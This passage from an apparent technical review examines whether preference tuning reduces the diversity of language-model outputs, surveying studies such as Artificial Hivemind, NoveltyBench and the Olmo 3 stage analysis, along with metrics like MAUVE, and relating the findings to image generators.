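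They also tried using the reward model without further training, by generating 16 summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. On the n-gram and embedding measures, this left across-prompt diversity about as high as before or higher, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the small loss. But this selection is mild, because it can make a given summary at most 16 times as probable, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

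Two other results don't fit a simple account of diversity loss. Raising the KL penalty reduced within-prompt diversity, the opposite of what the KL-regularized optimum predicts. In early tests on general instructions instead of summaries, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, which may explain this result.

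### Which stage of training removes diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. It uses 16 generated answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's value.

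| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think models learned to reason step by step from examples written by two other language models, and lost most of their diversity before any preference tuning. Anyone comparing only the first and last models would have wrongly blamed DPO or reinforcement learning. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models, whose training examples came from more sources and had left them more diverse. Image developers who train on hand-picked pictures before preference tuning should therefore measure diversity after each stage.

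RL-Zero retained 93% of its diversity without a KL penalty. Many of its rewards depend only on whether an answer is right, so different correct answers tie for the top score, which rarely happens with a preference score. The RL-Zero models also improved less, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same texts. On story prompts, the n-gram score of the Think models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. A language model judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so quality scores did not reveal the loss of diversity, as was also the case with images.

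*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the variety of stories by their attributes, such as setting, much as GRADE does for images. Instruction-tuned models wrote far less varied stories than base models, and in most cases larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. The gap between tuned and base models remained when the researchers asked for several varied stories in one request. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that some models are too varied for a given dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can move models toward the right level of variety whether they start above or below it.

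### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent study of repetition. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The study doesn't compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from preference fine-tuning.

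Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to have similar vectors. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from sharing a topic and format, but these don't explain all of it. The same caution applies to CLIP similarity, since two pictures of a fox are alike partly because both show a fox.

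Reading the answers shows how concentrated they are more clearly than the vectors do. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so they dispute the claim that the answers form two clusters, but they accept that the answers are concentrated.

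People might choose the river almost as often. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Their experiments with prompts also show that a diversity score can rise sharply without clear evidence of more distinct ideas. They told each model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, then computed the effective rank of the answers, an estimate of how many directions in feature space they use. The effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models pooled. But the effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The labelling model could not classify many of the new answers, so it may have missed some ideas.

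### Counting distinct answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measure diversity by counting distinct answers instead of using feature-space distances. They treat two answers as distinct if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100.

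They then had 20 models each answer 1,100 prompts ten times. Their utility score, from 0 to 10, measures quality as well as diversity. It gives no credit for repeated answers, and it assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A model would score 2.2 for giving the same perfect answer ten times and 5 for giving ten different answers of middling quality. The table shows some of the results.

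| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave the most distinct answers, but its utility was low because many were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the best utility of all 20 models. These models are old, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

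Unlike the Hivemind studies, NoveltyBench has a human baseline. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts and gave more distinct answers than eight samples from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro. All three models roughly matched the human group when the researchers kept the earlier answers in context and asked for a different one. The models could therefore still produce varied answers, though they rarely did so under ordinary sampling.

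### A taste for typical text

One explanation for these losses is that raters systematically prefer typical text to novel text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias in its account of Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 prompting method. On this view, collapse begins in the preference data, before any training algorithm is used.

Raters' preference for familiar outputs could sharply reduce the share of a less common style, even if it is as good as the more common one. Suppose two styles are equally good, but this preference adds α · log p_base to the reward of each. The KL-regularized optimum is then proportional to p_base^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, tuning squares the base probabilities and rescales them, so a style that would have kept its 5% share without this preference falls to 0.3%.

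Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An image model cannot list its options this way, although a language model can write several varied prompts for it. Researchers could test whether people who rate images have the same bias by checking whether they favour the base model's most common styles among pictures of equal technical quality.

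### MAUVE, a pooled metric for text

The closest text counterpart of FID is MAUVE, which *MAUVE* (2021) introduced. It compares generated texts with human ones in four steps:

1. An encoder turns every text into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into bins. P is the share of human texts in each bin, and Q is the share of generated texts.
3. The metric mixes the two distributions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. It then computes KL(Q ‖ R), which is large when the model writes things that people rarely write, and KL(P ‖ R), which is large when the model misses things that people do write.
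4. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R)), where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the curve through these points, and a perfect match scores 1.

The mixture is needed because at least one of the direct KL divergences is infinite if either set has a bin the other lacks (*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment*, 2025).

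Unlike FID, MAUVE has separate terms for poor-quality text and missing kinds of text, and it does not assume a normal distribution. But it combines the two terms into one score, so like FID it cannot distinguish poor quality from lost variety. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) uses separate precision and recall scores for this reason.

MAUVE is also not very sensitive to the loss of a minority style. Suppose 95% of human texts fall into one bin and 5% into another, and a model produces only texts from the first bin. With c = 5, the score is still about 0.97.

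*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) provides the most relevant test. Its models continued human text from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot conversations. Base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. MAUVE therefore responds to tuning, but the drop need not mean less diversity. A tuned model that wrote like a helpful assistant instead of a Reddit user would score badly even if its answers were highly varied. FID against photographs has the same problem. The base models' scores are also no higher than the 0.97 in the example above, so a model can score near-perfectly despite having lost a style.

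Like FID, MAUVE pools outputs from all prompts, so with one text per prompt it cannot detect a model that repeats one randomly chosen answer for each prompt. None of these studies reports both MAUVE and a per-prompt measure before and after preference tuning. Kirk and colleagues' summaries would suit this comparison well, because their loss of diversity within prompts is already known.

Human judgments support MAUVE mainly as a measure of quality, and they sometimes contradict it even there. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that MAUVE was the only measure tested that showed quality falling as text length increased for every model and sampling method. But in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment*, one sampling method scored higher on MAUVE on all three datasets, while raters consistently preferred the other for coherence and fluency.

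### The case that little of value is lost

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuned models mostly stop giving bad answers and combine the good ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial questions, such as whether the pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended requests for advice or opinions.

On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. This at first looks like a collapse in diversity, but the average answer length also rose from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

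The researchers then checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. For each of its answers to the open-ended requests, they generated five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered. Content missing from the chat answer tended to come from unhelpful base answers. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were more alike, but each contained more points of view because the chat model more often presented both sides, while the base model usually argued yes or no.

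This is good evidence that a drop in variation between answers can overstate how much useful information is lost. But it covers only questions and advice, and one long answer that surveys opinions is a better substitute for five short answers than one long story is for five different stories.

Only half of the argument applies to images. Tuning removes bad pictures, but one picture can rarely combine several good alternatives the way a written answer can present both sides of a debate. For example, a picture of a fox that is half photograph and half woodcut can't replace a photograph or a woodcut of a fox.

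### Counting only acceptable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, include a quality check in their diversity measure. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified a program's input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned something, and two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed. The researchers also tested models on 100 story prompts, using a language model to judge quality and similarity.

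Preference-tuned models were less diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning when measured by embedding distance, but more diverse, for both programs and stories, when measured by diversity among acceptable outputs. Their valid programs were more repetitive, but they wrote so many more of them that they still scored higher on the second measure.

An invented example with 20 pictures of a fox from each model shows how this can happen.

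| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pictures out of 20 | 16 | 7 |
| Usable pictures out of 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Distinct usable pictures | 5 | 6 |
| Distinct pictures among 8 usable ones | 5 | about 4 |

The base model looks much more varied in the first row, but most of its distinct pictures are failures. The tuned model does better in the third row, which matters most to someone who can make only 20 attempts. The base model does better again in the last row, which matters most to someone using a service that filters out bad pictures. That row compares the same number of usable pictures from each model, eight, because larger sets contain more repeats.

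The result also depends on the exact formula. The pairwise score that Shypula and colleagues define for programs counts a valid program and a broken one as different. If a model wrote 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones, its score would be 0.52. If it instead wrote that valid program all 32 times, the score would fall to zero, although the user would have lost nothing. Their count of distinct valid programs would be the same in both cases.

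Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss consists of removed errors. They measured the average distance among all answers and again among correct answers only, then compared the two falls. If tuning reduced the first from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.25 to 0.15, half of the loss would remain among correct answers. In their tests, the share that remained was

- 83% for instructions with checkable requirements,
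- 57% to 64% for mathematics, and
- 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another.

Neither side of the debate is right about every task. The estimates are rough because the base model's average includes only prompts it answered correctly at least twice, which are probably the easier ones. The figure of under 10% also relies on a general-purpose text encoder, which may miss differences in how programs work.

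Several image studies could use the same method with little extra work. In Zhang and Liu's tests of object placement, 32 images from the base model would include about five correct ones, enough to measure the average distance between them and compare it with the tuned model's. The animal pictures in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* would be even more useful, because the same models already have FID scores. If raters first removed animals with extra legs or missing heads, the distances between the remaining pictures would show how much of the 45% fall in DreamSim diversity was a loss of variety among good pictures.

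Researchers could also filter malformed images out of both the tuned model's and the base model's output before computing FID, KID or CMMD, so that the metrics don't count their removal by tuning as a change. The filter must not be the reward model used for tuning. If that model gives woodcuts low scores, the filter would discard them from the base model's images too, and the metrics would not detect that tuning had removed them.

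### What does not carry over to images

The numbers from text encoders do not apply to images. A similarity of 0.8 between two text answers has no fixed equivalent in CLIP or DINOv2 features. There is also no exact test of whether two images show the same thing, as there is for whether two programs produce the same output. The general relationship between within-prompt and pooled measures still holds for images because it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

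The studies also differ in their sampling settings. Language models choose each word at random, and a temperature below 1 makes likely words even likelier. Suppose one word decides between a common answer with a probability of 95% and a rare one with 5%. At a temperature of 0.6, which Karouzos and colleagues used, the rare answer's probability falls to 0.7%. They also used top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest words until their combined probability reaches a limit, here 95%. The common answer alone exceeds that limit, so the rare one would never appear, even from the base model. It would also never appear with the settings in *Artificial Hivemind*, a temperature of 1 and a limit of 90%. Both studies could therefore miss the loss of a rare answer because their settings had already removed it. Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which is better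 for detecting such a loss.

Most diffusion and flow models have no temperature. Their nearest equivalent is guidance strength, so a comparison of a base model with its tuned version should use the same guidance for both.

The biggest difference between text and images here is style. NoveltyBench deliberately ignores differences in style, tone and length because they add little for someone who wants a different answer. In pictures, style can be the whole difference between two useful options, such as a photograph and a woodcut of the same fox. Text encoders also seem to register little of a model's writing style. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to unrelated requests and found a median similarity of 0.111 for answers from the same model and 0.109 for answers from different models. Inception features respond even to image compression, so a glossy finish on every picture should affect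 FID much more than a shared writing style affects these text measures. The small loss of across-prompt diversity that Kirk and colleagues found in summaries is therefore a poor guide to how much an image model might lose.
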